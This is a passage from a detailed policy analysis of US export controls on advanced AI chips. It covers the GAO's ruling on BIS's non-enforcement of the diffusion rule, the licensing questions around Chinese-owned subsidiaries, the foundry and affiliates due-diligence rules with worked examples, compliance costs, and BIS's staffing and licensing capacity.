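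At the same meeting, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that some companies had heard they could still use the license exceptions the diffusion rule had created. An exporter that did so would be relying on one part of the rule while ignoring the rest. He said other companies did not know whether the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 still applied. BIS took almost a year to answer that question for one important group of buyers.

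One of the three guidance documents that BIS issued on the day of the announcement also caused confusion. In it, BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had resulted from violations of US export controls, so a company that took any action "with respect to" them risked committing a violation itself. Woolf said that the association's members did not know what that phrase covered. Many sold or moved ordinary goods and could not tell whether their business involved one of these chips.

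### The Government Accountability Office's decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether BIS's announcement was itself a rule. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and issues opinions on the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Under that law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. BIS had not sent its press release to Congress or GAO.

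GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) distinguished BIS's announced rescission of the rule from its instruction not to enforce it. The rescission was still only a plan, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out, so Congress had nothing to review yet. By contrast, officials were already following the instruction not to enforce the rule, and BIS had neither asked for comments on it nor described it as a draft.

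GAO then checked whether the instruction met the law's definition of a rule, which is roughly an agency statement that applies in the future and either carries out or sets policy or describes how the agency works. The instruction came from Commerce, applied from then on to every company subject to the diffusion rule, and reversed the previous administration's policy.

Commerce argued that the announcement was not final, citing a test that a federal appeals court had used. GAO answered that courts use that test to decide when someone may sue an agency, while the Congressional Review Act is about when Congress may review an agency's actions.

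The law exempts three kinds of rule. GAO quickly dismissed the exemptions for rules that concern one named party and rules on an agency's own management or staff. Most of the argument was about the third exemption, for rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce compared its instruction to the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy on prosecuting illegal entry, which GAO had found exempt. GAO replied that the 2018 policy had not changed people's legal rights and duties, whereas BIS had freed exporters from obtaining licenses, filing reports and meeting other conditions. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that outsiders were unaffected.

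This comparison is the weakest part of the decision, since the diffusion rule's text had not changed either. GAO had a better comparison in the Education Department's treatment of student loans. For twelve months the department held back penalties for missed payments, but borrowers still owed the payments and the penalties were to return. GAO had also found that policy exempt. BIS, by contrast, promised every exporter that it would disregard the diffusion rule altogether, and set no date for enforcing it again.

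The non-enforcement policy therefore could not lawfully take effect until Commerce submitted it to Congress. GAO did not order Commerce to enforce the diffusion rule, and BIS did not start doing so. Warren entered the decision in the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026) on May 18. Congress could have voted to disapprove the policy, but the disapproval would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

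After the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule, Pillsbury told exporters that the rule remained in effect and that no legally valid action had excused them from it. The firm recommended that they keep checking transactions against the rule, which was similar to what Laird had said a year earlier.

### Selling to a Chinese company outside China

The most serious confusion was about an older requirement that BIS never meant to drop. For example, a Chinese AI company's subsidiary in Malaysia might want to buy Nvidia's best chips.

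Before January 2025, the seller needed a license. Malaysia was not on the list of restricted destinations, but the November 2023 headquarters requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR applied to the sale because the buyer's parent was Chinese.

The diffusion rule then moved the requirement for top-tier chips to section 742.6 and merged it into the new worldwide license requirement. As long as every foreign sale needed a license, a separate provision for Chinese subsidiaries seemed unnecessary.

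When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it became unclear whether the seller still needed a license. Section 744.23 no longer covered the chips, and the worldwide requirement in section 742.6 was part of the rule that BIS had told its officials to ignore. The seller's lawyer could argue that BIS had no license requirement left to enforce. Another lawyer could answer that the duty to get a license predated the diffusion rule and survived it. The second view made more sense as policy. On the first view, the subsidiary would have needed a license for weaker data center chips, which section 744.23 still covered, but not for the most powerful ones.

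BIS took the second view on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement and had suspended only the diffusion rule's new requirements. The May 2025 announcement had contained no such limit. Kessler had instructed officials not to enforce the rule, and the press release did not mention Chinese subsidiaries.

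Until further notice, BIS allowed genuine data center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, Hogan Lovells read this as covering operators that might have received chips without the necessary license. The guidance offered no similar relief to sellers and referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

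Several law firms described the guidance as a clarification. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* traced it to questions from industry, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) said it resolved an ambiguity left by the rollback of the diffusion rule. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

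Others saw an admission that BIS had failed to enforce its controls. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favors strict controls on China, argued in FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that BIS had partly suspended the requirement, whether by accident or on purpose. He took the relief for data centers as a sign that American firms had sold chips to Chinese companies during that time. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, also spoke of a loophole but praised the administration for closing it.

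Both readings have some merit. The license requirement never left the regulations, so the lawyers and officials had a good case that the law had not changed. But exporters could reasonably doubt that BIS would enforce it, and Woolf had told a BIS committee in June 2025 that companies were unsure about the 2023 rule. BIS could have answered him then with a paragraph on its website. Burnham's argument also has a flaw. He said the government had opened a loophole, yet he called the chips "unlawfully procured". If BIS really had suspended the requirement, it is much less clear that the buyers broke the law.

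Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold this way. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that sales might have gone on for almost a year and that the number was unknown. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* repeated an estimate of hundreds of thousands, which came from a single source who spoke to the South China Morning Post. Burnham pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where companies from many countries were building data centers.

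### The formal rescission and the dispute over past deals

BIS never issued the promised replacement in the form it had described. Commerce sent a draft global chip rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. BIS removed the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, through the remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This was an interim final rule that took effect on publication, so BIS probably could have removed the diffusion rule the same way in 2025 without waiting for a replacement.

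The rescission ended the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and several license exceptions. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept the license exception for chips moving through manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The Malaysian subsidiary's order now needs a license because its parent is Chinese and because Malaysia is one of the five countries BIS added over the risk of diversion. The company could try renting the same chips from a local operator, but the new rule also restricts large rentals by Chinese companies. BIS justified that restriction by arguing that rented chips, like purchased ones, could train models for military and intelligence work.

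Rentals that began before November are harder to judge. BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US export controls did not bar such rentals before the new rule. BIS nevertheless gave data centers already supplying a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions."

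Morrison Foerster objected that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these earlier deals. BIS's introduction to the rule leaves room for this dispute. BIS described its new control as a logical extension of an existing one, under which a company needs a license to export chips "for" a business headquartered in China. If "for" refers only to the company that receives the chips, a Malaysian operator with Chinese tenants had done nothing wrong. If it also covers chips that an operator buys to serve a Chinese tenant, the supplier may have needed a license all along.

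BIS's own earlier guidance favors the narrower meaning. In May 2025, according to Reed Smith, BIS warned suppliers and cloud providers about training AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It would have been odd to limit the warning to those uses if every chip bought to serve a Chinese tenant already needed a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies with money at stake in the answer, but the 2009 opinion supports their case independently of the firm's word. The operators have until February 17, 2027, to obtain their licenses, and to apply they will presumably have to tell BIS about the deals whose legality is in dispute.

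## What must chip makers and exporters check, and what does it cost them?

Whichever rules apply, a company must establish how powerful a chip is and who is buying it before shipping it. This is easy for an Nvidia server going to Microsoft, but hard when an unfamiliar company brings its own design to a chip factory or when private shareholders in China own the buyer. In 2025 BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule for unfamiliar designs and the affiliates rule for hidden owners.

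### Why a factory may not know what it is making

A contract factory such as TSMC receives a design file from its customer and prints the pattern many times on a silicon wafer. Each copy is called a die, and the packager mounts one or more dies in a housing to make the finished chip.

The factory knows the die's size and the manufacturing process, but it may not know how the finished chip will perform. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons. The contract may forbid the factory to study confidential parts of the design file. Even engineers who are allowed to read the file can find it hard to work out the chip's performance. A separate packaging company can also join several modest dies into one powerful chip after the dies leave the factory.

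In 2023 BIS tried to help factories by telling them to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.) By January 2025 BIS had concluded that some chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then have a packager build it into a larger product.

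By then, TSMC had already made restricted chips for Huawei. The House Select Committee on China (2026) described the case in an August 2026 letter to BIS from its chairman, Moolenaar. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had ordered the dies, presented them as its own products and passed them on to Huawei. The committee cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million, and wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024.

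TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, which is consistent with the legal maximum of twice the transaction's value. An accurate description of the chip would probably have stopped the sale even if TSMC had not known of Huawei's involvement, because Sophgo was Chinese and TSMC would have needed a license to supply it with chips that powerful.

### How the presumption works

The foundry due diligence rule presumes that any logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) belongs in the top tier if it is made with the 16/14 nanometer process or a more advanced one. Chip makers introduced that process in the mid-2010s, so the presumption also covers many chips for phones, cars and network equipment. It binds only the factory and the packager, not later sellers.

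A trusted designer can overcome the presumption. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. A company not on the list could still count as an "authorized" designer if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up largely of US partners, had no Chinese parent, and supplied the factory with information to report to BIS every quarter. The vetting form for these designers includes questions about whether the customer has named a freight forwarder as the final destination or seems to be paying too much.

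Chip designers' authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026, to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the deadline to December 31. A designer that applies on the last day can keep its authorized status for 180 days, until late June 2027, after which it needs BIS's approval.

Without a trusted designer, the factory must either package the chip itself, outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, or use one of 24 approved packagers. The packager must attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS gives no separate figure for 2028 in its explanation of the rule.

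The company giving the attestation does not count individual transistors. It estimates the number for each die and adds up the dies in the package:

transistors per die = transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter × area of the die

For example, a process might fit 90 million transistors in a square millimeter, and a customer might order a die of 300 square millimeters:

90 million × 300 = 27 billion

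A chip with one of these dies is below the limit, but a chip with two has 54 billion transistors and is well above it. The factory can count the transistors on a single die, but only the packager knows how many dies went into the chip.

### What the chip industry asked BIS to change

Fang-Wei Lin, a former lawyer at TSMC, and Barath Harithas wrote in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* that the foundry rule had reached further than the industry expected. A factory might be unable to export a chip far less powerful than an AI processor because no trusted party could vouch for it. They also found that most of the work fell to factories, which had to collect information from designers, check it against what packagers told them and report to BIS.

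The Semiconductor Industry Association sent its requests in March 2025. Its members design, make and package chips, so they would save money if BIS granted them. But most of the requests concerned particular steps in production, and an outsider can judge them without relying on the association's claims about costs.

The association's most convincing complaint was that the rule required the packager's attestation too early. If the designer was neither approved nor authorized, the factory needed the attestation before it could ship the wafer to the packager. The packager had not yet received the dies or finished the chip, so it could only attest to what it planned to do. The association asked BIS to let factories ship to approved packagers without the attestation. BIS would have given up little by agreeing, because it had already vetted those packagers.

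The association also asked BIS to exempt "multi-project wafers", on which several customers share the space and cost of making prototypes. Each design yields a few hundred dies. If BIS would not exempt these wafers altogether, the association suggested a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer on each production run. A few hundred prototypes are a small risk compared with the millions of dies Huawei obtained through Sophgo, although a customer could place many such orders under different names.

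The association also made a broader request, to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The danger, as BIS described, is that a packager could join several small dies into a large chip. The association anticipated this and offered to exclude chips with high-bandwidth memory or with connections for joining dies from the exemption. With that condition the exemption looks reasonable, and it would have freed many ordinary chips from the presumption.

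The association wanted BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the factory produce an even surface. But BIS's formula uses the area of the die, so the number of dummy transistors doesn't affect the result, and excluding them would require a different counting method. The association had a stronger case when it said that a company that only tests chips cannot vouch for their contents. BIS's list of approved packagers includes firms known mainly for testing, such as Taiwan's Ardentec.

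The association's weakest request was to let an approved packager's Chinese sites ship chips if the foreign parent company provided an attestation. By the time Lin and Harithas wrote, TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had reportedly stopped shipping orders to packaging plants in China even when the packager was approved, which was stricter than the association thought necessary.

### The narrower rule of November 2026

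The decision not to enforce the AI diffusion rule also raised doubts about the foundry rule. The foundry rule relied on a worldwide license requirement that first appeared in the diffusion rule, so a factory could argue that BIS had stopped enforcing both. In August 2026, Moolenaar asked BIS to rule out that reading. He added that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other factories had kept following the foundry rule.

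BIS settled the matter in November by keeping the presumption but reducing the number of ways to overcome it for designers in places where AI chips need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and it depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that BIS had sharply cut back the approved-packager route to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. The article described concern about the effect on Samsung's contract factories and on Korean packagers, which had used the route to handle such customers' orders quickly.

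The change matters most to companies that had no other route. A design firm in Singapore or Malaysia could not become an authorized designer because neither country is in the eligible groups, so it depended on a packager's attestation unless BIS approved it by name. Chinese designers were in the same position. A CSIS article by Lin and Harithas had advised them to move their orders to approved packagers outside China, but that advice now helps them much less. BIS has made it harder to repeat what Sophgo did, but an honest Singaporean company with a chip for home routers may now also have to apply for approval or a license.

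### Who owns the customer?

The affiliates rule, with its 50 percent ownership test, applied to far more than chips. Exporters had to check a company's owners against three lists and add together the stakes of all listed owners, including stakes held through other companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than 3,000 names on the Entity List, about 400 on a list of military end users, and more than 13,000 in the relevant parts of the Treasury's sanctions list.

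Suppose a distributor in Vietnam wants to buy American network equipment and has these shareholders:

| Shareholder | Stake in the distributor | What the exporter finds |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company in Hong Kong | 30% | A company on the Entity List owns 60% of it |
| Electronics maker in Shenzhen | 20% | It is on the military end user list |
| The founders and a private fund | 50% | No listed owners |

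The exporter begins with the holding company. A listed company owns more than half of it, so the holding company is itself restricted and its whole stake in the distributor counts:

30% + 20% = 50%

The distributor is therefore restricted, under the strictest conditions that apply to any of its listed owners. An exporter who multiplied the stakes along the chain would have reached a different answer:

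(60% × 30%) + 20% = 38%

That exporter would have cleared the sale by mistake. A small change in ownership can also change the total sharply. If the Entity List company held 49 percent of the holding company instead of 60, the holding company's stake would not count, and the total would fall to 20 percent.

For each private Chinese shareholder, the exporter needs to know the names and percentages of its owners, and then of their owners, until the chain ends. It has to check every name against the lists and consider whether an unlisted company might still be a military end user. It also has to repeat the work, since a company can sell a stake after the check. If the exporter knows of a listed owner but cannot determine its percentage, it has to apply for a license. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025) reports that the application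 must name the listed owners and explain how the exporter tried to establish their share.

AI chip exporters were already tracing a buyer's ultimate parent, but the affiliates rule required a fuller search. The Vietnamese distributor might have no Chinese parent, since no single company owns most of it, so an exporter could discover the problem only by adding up the minority stakes.

### The industry's objections and the suspension

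The association's comments of October 2025 focused on whether companies could do this work at all. Its members buy ownership data from screening companies, which use different sources and sometimes disagree about who owns a firm. The association thought most available software could not yet add up stakes held by several listed owners, so a program might have cleared the distributor in the example. It also warned that authorities in some countries might treat inquiries about military customers as espionage, which would put local staff at risk. BIS described "significant minority ownership" by a listed party as a red flag but did not say what percentage was significant.

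The association asked for a delay of at least 60 days so that companies, which had received little warning, could update their software and train staff.

It also argued that BIS should restrict only those affiliates for which it had evidence of diversion, and pointed out that the rule gave no examples. BIS answered that it had been spending a great deal of effort adding newly created front companies to the Entity List, one rule at a time. That is a good reason to want a general rule, but a percentage test catches only companies whose listed owners hold shares in them. A front company could pass the test by putting its shares in the name of an unlisted friend, though an exporter that knew about the arrangement would still break the law by selling to it.

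Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) set the rule's one-year suspension to end on November 9, 2026, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. The industry's objections do not seem to have decided the matter, since BIS said it had not considered the public comments in making the extension and would do so in later rules. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the decision to the truce between the two governments. On the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American companies suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

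In early December 2026 the rule is still suspended, and the suspension has about five weeks left. An exporter has to decide whether to keep paying for ownership data that it may legally need in January or may not need for another year.

### What do the checks cost?

BIS has to estimate the paperwork that its rules create, and for the foundry rule it expected 375 more license applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, and 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in total:

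(375 × 29.4 ÷ 60) + 385 ≈ 569 hours

That is less than a third of one employee's working year for the entire industry, or about $114,000 at $200 an hour. It averages less than 14 minutes per submission, which may be enough to enter answers a company already has but is not enough to investigate an unknown designer, negotiate an attestation with a packager or resolve a red flag.

For the affiliates rule, BIS's latest notice gives 29.7 minutes for a license application and 15 hours for a company's request to be removed from the Entity List or to change its entry. These figures leave out the ownership search, which is most of the work. A distributor that spent one hour on each of 5,000 customers would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half employees for a year. BIS did not analyze the effect on small businesses for either the foundry rule or the extension. The law requires that analysis only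 when an agency must first propose a rule and take comments, and export control rules are exempt from that step.

BIS has an interest in low cost estimates, and industry has an interest in high ones. The association called the burden of both rules substantial but did not estimate its cost. It told BIS in October 2025 that its members were awaiting decisions on licenses worth billions of dollars. That figure measures delayed business rather than lost sales, since BIS may later approve some of the licenses. The association also predicted that foreign customers would replace American parts to avoid the ownership checks. This is plausible for ordinary components that buyers can get elsewhere, but much less so for the best AI chips. The government suspended the rule so soon that such losses had little time to appear.

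CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a survey that covers licensing more than the cost of checks. CSIS reached senior compliance staff through the Semiconductor Industry Association and two other trade associations, and received 31 substantive responses. The respondents know the process well, but they work for companies that want faster approvals, and 31 responses are too few to estimate costs for a whole industry.

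### Large firms and small firms

A company with ten foreign customers may need the same screening software and legal advice as one with a thousand, but has fewer sales to pay for them. Timura and Toussaint wrote that the affiliates rule had been especially hard on small and medium-sized companies without sophisticated compliance programs. They are trade lawyers who sell help with such programs, but people on the enforcement side have noticed a similar problem. Export Compliance Daily's *Smaller Firms Still Surprisingly Naive About Export Compliance Obligations, Panel Says* (2025) quotes one panelist, Shagina, describing smaller firms as "much more ill-equipped to understand due diligence". She thought this was one reason enforcement of the controls on Russia had lagged, and praised BIS for investing in guidance for small businesses.

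Small exporters have since had less of that help. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* found that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties were rising. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), which drew on experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia, also described the Commerce Department as concentrating on enforcement and talking less with industry. It proposed four steps to keep compliance manageable.

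The foundry rule similarly favors established companies. Nvidia and Apple were on the approved list from the first day, while a start-up has to supply information for its foundry's reports, apply to BIS and wait for several departments to review the application. Start-ups also benefit most from sharing a wafer, so the paperwork on prototypes probably burdens them most.

This does little to excuse the largest companies. One percent of the Sophgo business would have been about $5 million, enough to pay for many engineers and investigators. TSMC knew its own process and the size of the dies, so it could have estimated their transistor count long before BIS required it. The estimate would not have revealed Huawei's involvement, but a very high count in a little-known designer's chip would have been a reason to ask more questions. If its contracts prevented it from examining a design, TSMC had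 the bargaining power to ask for different ones. Once the case became public, TSMC cut ties with other customers over similar concerns, which suggests that it could have been more cautious all along.

The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in March 2025 that its members were investing more than half a trillion dollars in American production. Companies on that scale can pay for careful checks on the buyers of AI chips, who are fairly few and place large orders. The same effort would be out of proportion for a small distributor selling cheap components to thousands of customers. But even a rich company cannot get a shareholder register that a private Chinese firm keeps secret, or make it safe for an employee in China to look for one.

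## Does the Commerce Department have the capacity to license and enforce?

After an exporter finishes its own checks, BIS decides on the license and can send someone abroad to see whether the goods arrived. BIS processed nearly 38,000 license applications in fiscal 2023 and made more than 1,500 checks on foreign buyers in calendar 2023. It has since lost about a fifth of its staff, although Congress has raised its budget. Former officials disagree about whether it most needs money, better data, help from other governments or steadier policy. In late 2026, former employees alleged that superiors had kept them from doing work they were able to do.

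### What happens to a license application

Suppose a server maker applies to send 200 servers to a data center in Malaysia. The application names the buyer, its ultimate parent and the intended use. A licensing officer in Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licenses and writes rules, checks whether the technical description makes sense and which review policy applies. Enforcement analysts search intelligence and past investigations for evidence against the buyer.

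Under section 750.4 of the EAR, BIS has nine days to decide a license application itself, return it or refer it to the Defense, Energy and State Departments. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend an answer. If they disagree, a committee of the four departments takes up the case, and a department that loses can appeal as far as the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, but time spent on some steps, such as a visit to the buyer before approval, doesn't count toward that limit. BIS can also add conditions to the license, such as a limit on who may use the servers.

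Much of this licensing work leads to no export. Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* reports that Matt Borman, who left BIS in early 2025 after more than two decades, said exporters use only about half of the licenses they obtain.

### What happens on an end-use check

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign company to find out whether it is a genuine business and what it has done, or will do, with American goods. BIS analysts choose the company, and BIS asks the host government to allow the visit. An export control officer, a BIS employee posted abroad, usually makes the visit. At a data center, the officer would compare the installed servers with the shipping papers.

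The host government can block these checks by not answering. Kurland (2024), then BIS's deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a Senate subcommittee how the bureau had dealt with this. Since October 2022, a government has had 60 days to let a check go ahead. After that, BIS may put the company it wants to check on its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using license exceptions to supply the company and requires them to keep extra records. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List. China allowed no checks in the two years before this policy, and BIS completed more than 130 there in the year and a half after it began.

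In April 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine locations. Beijing and Frankfurt had two each, and Singapore had the only one in Southeast Asia. If these officers had made all of the previous year's checks themselves, each would have had to make about 136:

1,500 ÷ 11 ≈ 136

That is more than one every two working days, in over 60 countries. Most of the checks concerned Russian and Iranian procurement or exports that might help China's military, so the officers had to divide their time between AI chips and other goods, such as aircraft parts and ordinary electronics. A check also confirms only where the servers are that day. In Goodrich's story about the vanishing data center, the operators packed up their chips after an inspection.

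### Fewer people, more money

The best evidence of a bottleneck is a Bloomberg investigation from spring 2026, which TTNews republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It draws on more than 20 unnamed sources, personnel data and an industry letter.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| All BIS staff | About 530 in 2024 | 101 fewer, a fall of 19% |
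| Export Administration staff | 218 in the fiscal 2025 budget request | Nearly a fifth of them gone |
| License applications | 2024 level | 15% lower in 2025 |
| Licenses processed | 2024 level | About 25% lower in 2025 |
| Average processing time | 38 days for all licenses, fiscal 2023 | 76 days for chip companies' exports to allies, first half of 2025 |

The bureau lost much of its experience. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had been held by three people. Nine of the officials who left had worked at BIS for at least a decade. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers had left. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg that such cuts make it harder to draft rules, foresee their side effects and process licenses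 on time.

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, from about $191 million to about $235 million. BIS planned to spend most of the increase on hundreds of new enforcement jobs and hoped to hire 100 people by July. That would roughly restore its 2024 headcount, but with more agents and fewer people who can judge license applications.

The processing times in the table do not show that BIS became twice as slow, because the 38-day average covers every kind of export and the 76-day average comes from members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which wants faster approvals. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chip exports to allies need a license only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. Those cases are harder than most. Still, an average of 76 days is close to the 90-day limit for the whole process.

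The same person blamed the drop in processed licenses partly on fewer applications and partly on the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. These two causes could account for nearly all of it. If companies filed 85 percent as many applications as before, and BIS processed none for 43 days and had no time to catch up, its output would have fallen by a quarter:

0.85 × (322 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.75

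The shutdown in October and November cannot explain delays in the first half of the year. Bloomberg attributed those to a months-long pause that began soon after President Trump took office, when BIS told its licensing officers to stop processing all licenses. Bloomberg examined photographs of an officer's written procedures that supported this account. Under Secretary Kessler reportedly told staff in February 2026 that there had been no pause, and some of them groaned. The person familiar with the bureau called that account of the meeting false.

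Several people also told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, and earlier under secretaries rarely looked at individual ones. When companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him. That is quick for companies whose executives can reach him, but of little use to small exporters.

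The administration defends its closer control of licensing. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that the days of "rubberstamping" were over, and Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that BIS had previously approved licenses that way even for companies on the Entity List. BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, but that rate is weak evidence of careless review because exporters seldom apply for sales that BIS is sure to refuse.

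### What do former officials think is missing?

Kevin Wolf, who ran Export Administration under President Obama, is most concerned about expertise. At a House hearing in November 2025, he urged lawmakers to help BIS hire more subject specialists, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience, according to Medill on the Hill, a student news service at Northwestern University. Enforcing the ownership rules takes some of these skills, because someone has to read a Chinese company register before BIS can tell whether an exporter has traced the right shareholders.

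Borman agrees that BIS needs more analysts, and adds that many prefer the better pay in industry. But Borman mainly asks for data. BIS did not learn what was actually leaving the United States under its licenses until President George W. Bush's second term, and it still lacks complete information about shipments between other countries. If a distributor sends American servers to Malaysia and someone later sends them to China, US export records show only the first trip. With a larger budget, BIS could buy better software, but it would still need the Malaysian customs records.

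Kurland's testimony relied heavily on such cooperation. By 2024, BIS had arranged to share data with the European Union's anti-fraud office, which can see customs records from all 27 member countries. It also had an analyst in Ottawa and joint enforcement groups with Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. None of these partners is in Southeast Asia, the region where BIS later said it was most concerned about diverted AI chips. Kurland also called companies and universities the first line of defense, which leaves much of the work to exporters that have struggled with ownership checks. According to Bloomberg, the BIS office that worked with allies on export controls has since become completely vacant.

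Alan Estevez defended the rushed diffusion rule by saying that new officials can lose months learning how to issue a rule. If he was right, turnover in senior posts has weakened BIS more than one would conclude from its headcount.

David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee on February 24 that the stakes of the bureau's mission had "never been higher" (Peters 2026). He called for more funding and staff, and lawmakers voiced concern about possible political influence on license approvals, according to the hearing summary in Govly's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). The small number of officers abroad supports his request, though agency heads nearly always want larger budgets. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved bills to post more officers abroad and modernize BIS's computer systems, according to Govly's *Markup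 on Various Measures* (2026).

Wolf and Borman both later joined the law firm Akin, whose clients would like faster licensing. But their proposals would also help BIS refuse bad applications, so their ties to Akin are only a weak reason to doubt the proposals. Borman also thinks the chip controls have kept Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips. He considers new controls easy to issue but much harder to aim well.

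Unclear policy has wasted some of the capacity BIS already had. For example, according to Bloomberg, career staff warned Kessler that the affiliates rule would be difficult to carry out, and the administration then suspended it in a trade truce. The person familiar with BIS disputes that staff gave this warning, but not that the rule was suspended. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term and is now at the law firm Wiley, was more sympathetic. She said "massive geopolitical issues" were shaping relations with China, and praised Kessler for replacing the Biden administration's country caps with strict terms for individual deals.

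The shortage of agents and officers abroad is mostly a funding problem, and Congress has begun to provide the money. Getting the missing data on trade between other countries depends on those countries' governments. Even with more money, BIS cannot quickly replace an expert who left after 20 years, and more staff would not have helped during a months-long pause on licenses.

### The H200 licenses as a test of review

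BIS's January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China tests how well the bureau reviews a few very important applications. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory. The earlier presumption of denial required little judgment from licensing officers, whereas under the new policy BIS had to decide whether each buyer was acceptable.

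The Bureau of Industry and Security set several conditions in addition to prompt supply for American customers and independent laboratory tests:

- An exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Production for China may not take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users.
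- The Chinese buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list remote users who are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent companies are based there.

BIS can check the conditions on American supply fairly easily, because Nvidia and AMD know what they have made and sold. The laboratory, which may test a sample from each batch, can confirm that the chips are H200s. But compliance with the conditions on users depends on what a Chinese company does inside its own data centers after delivery. BIS said it would routinely check whether the relevant certifications are accurate, but doing so in China may require a visit that Beijing has to permit.

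The Commerce Department expected the change to bring only 100 more applications a year and to add a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork for companies. At its own estimate of 29.7 minutes per application, the total should have been 49.5 hours. Neither figure includes the time officials need to study the buyers.

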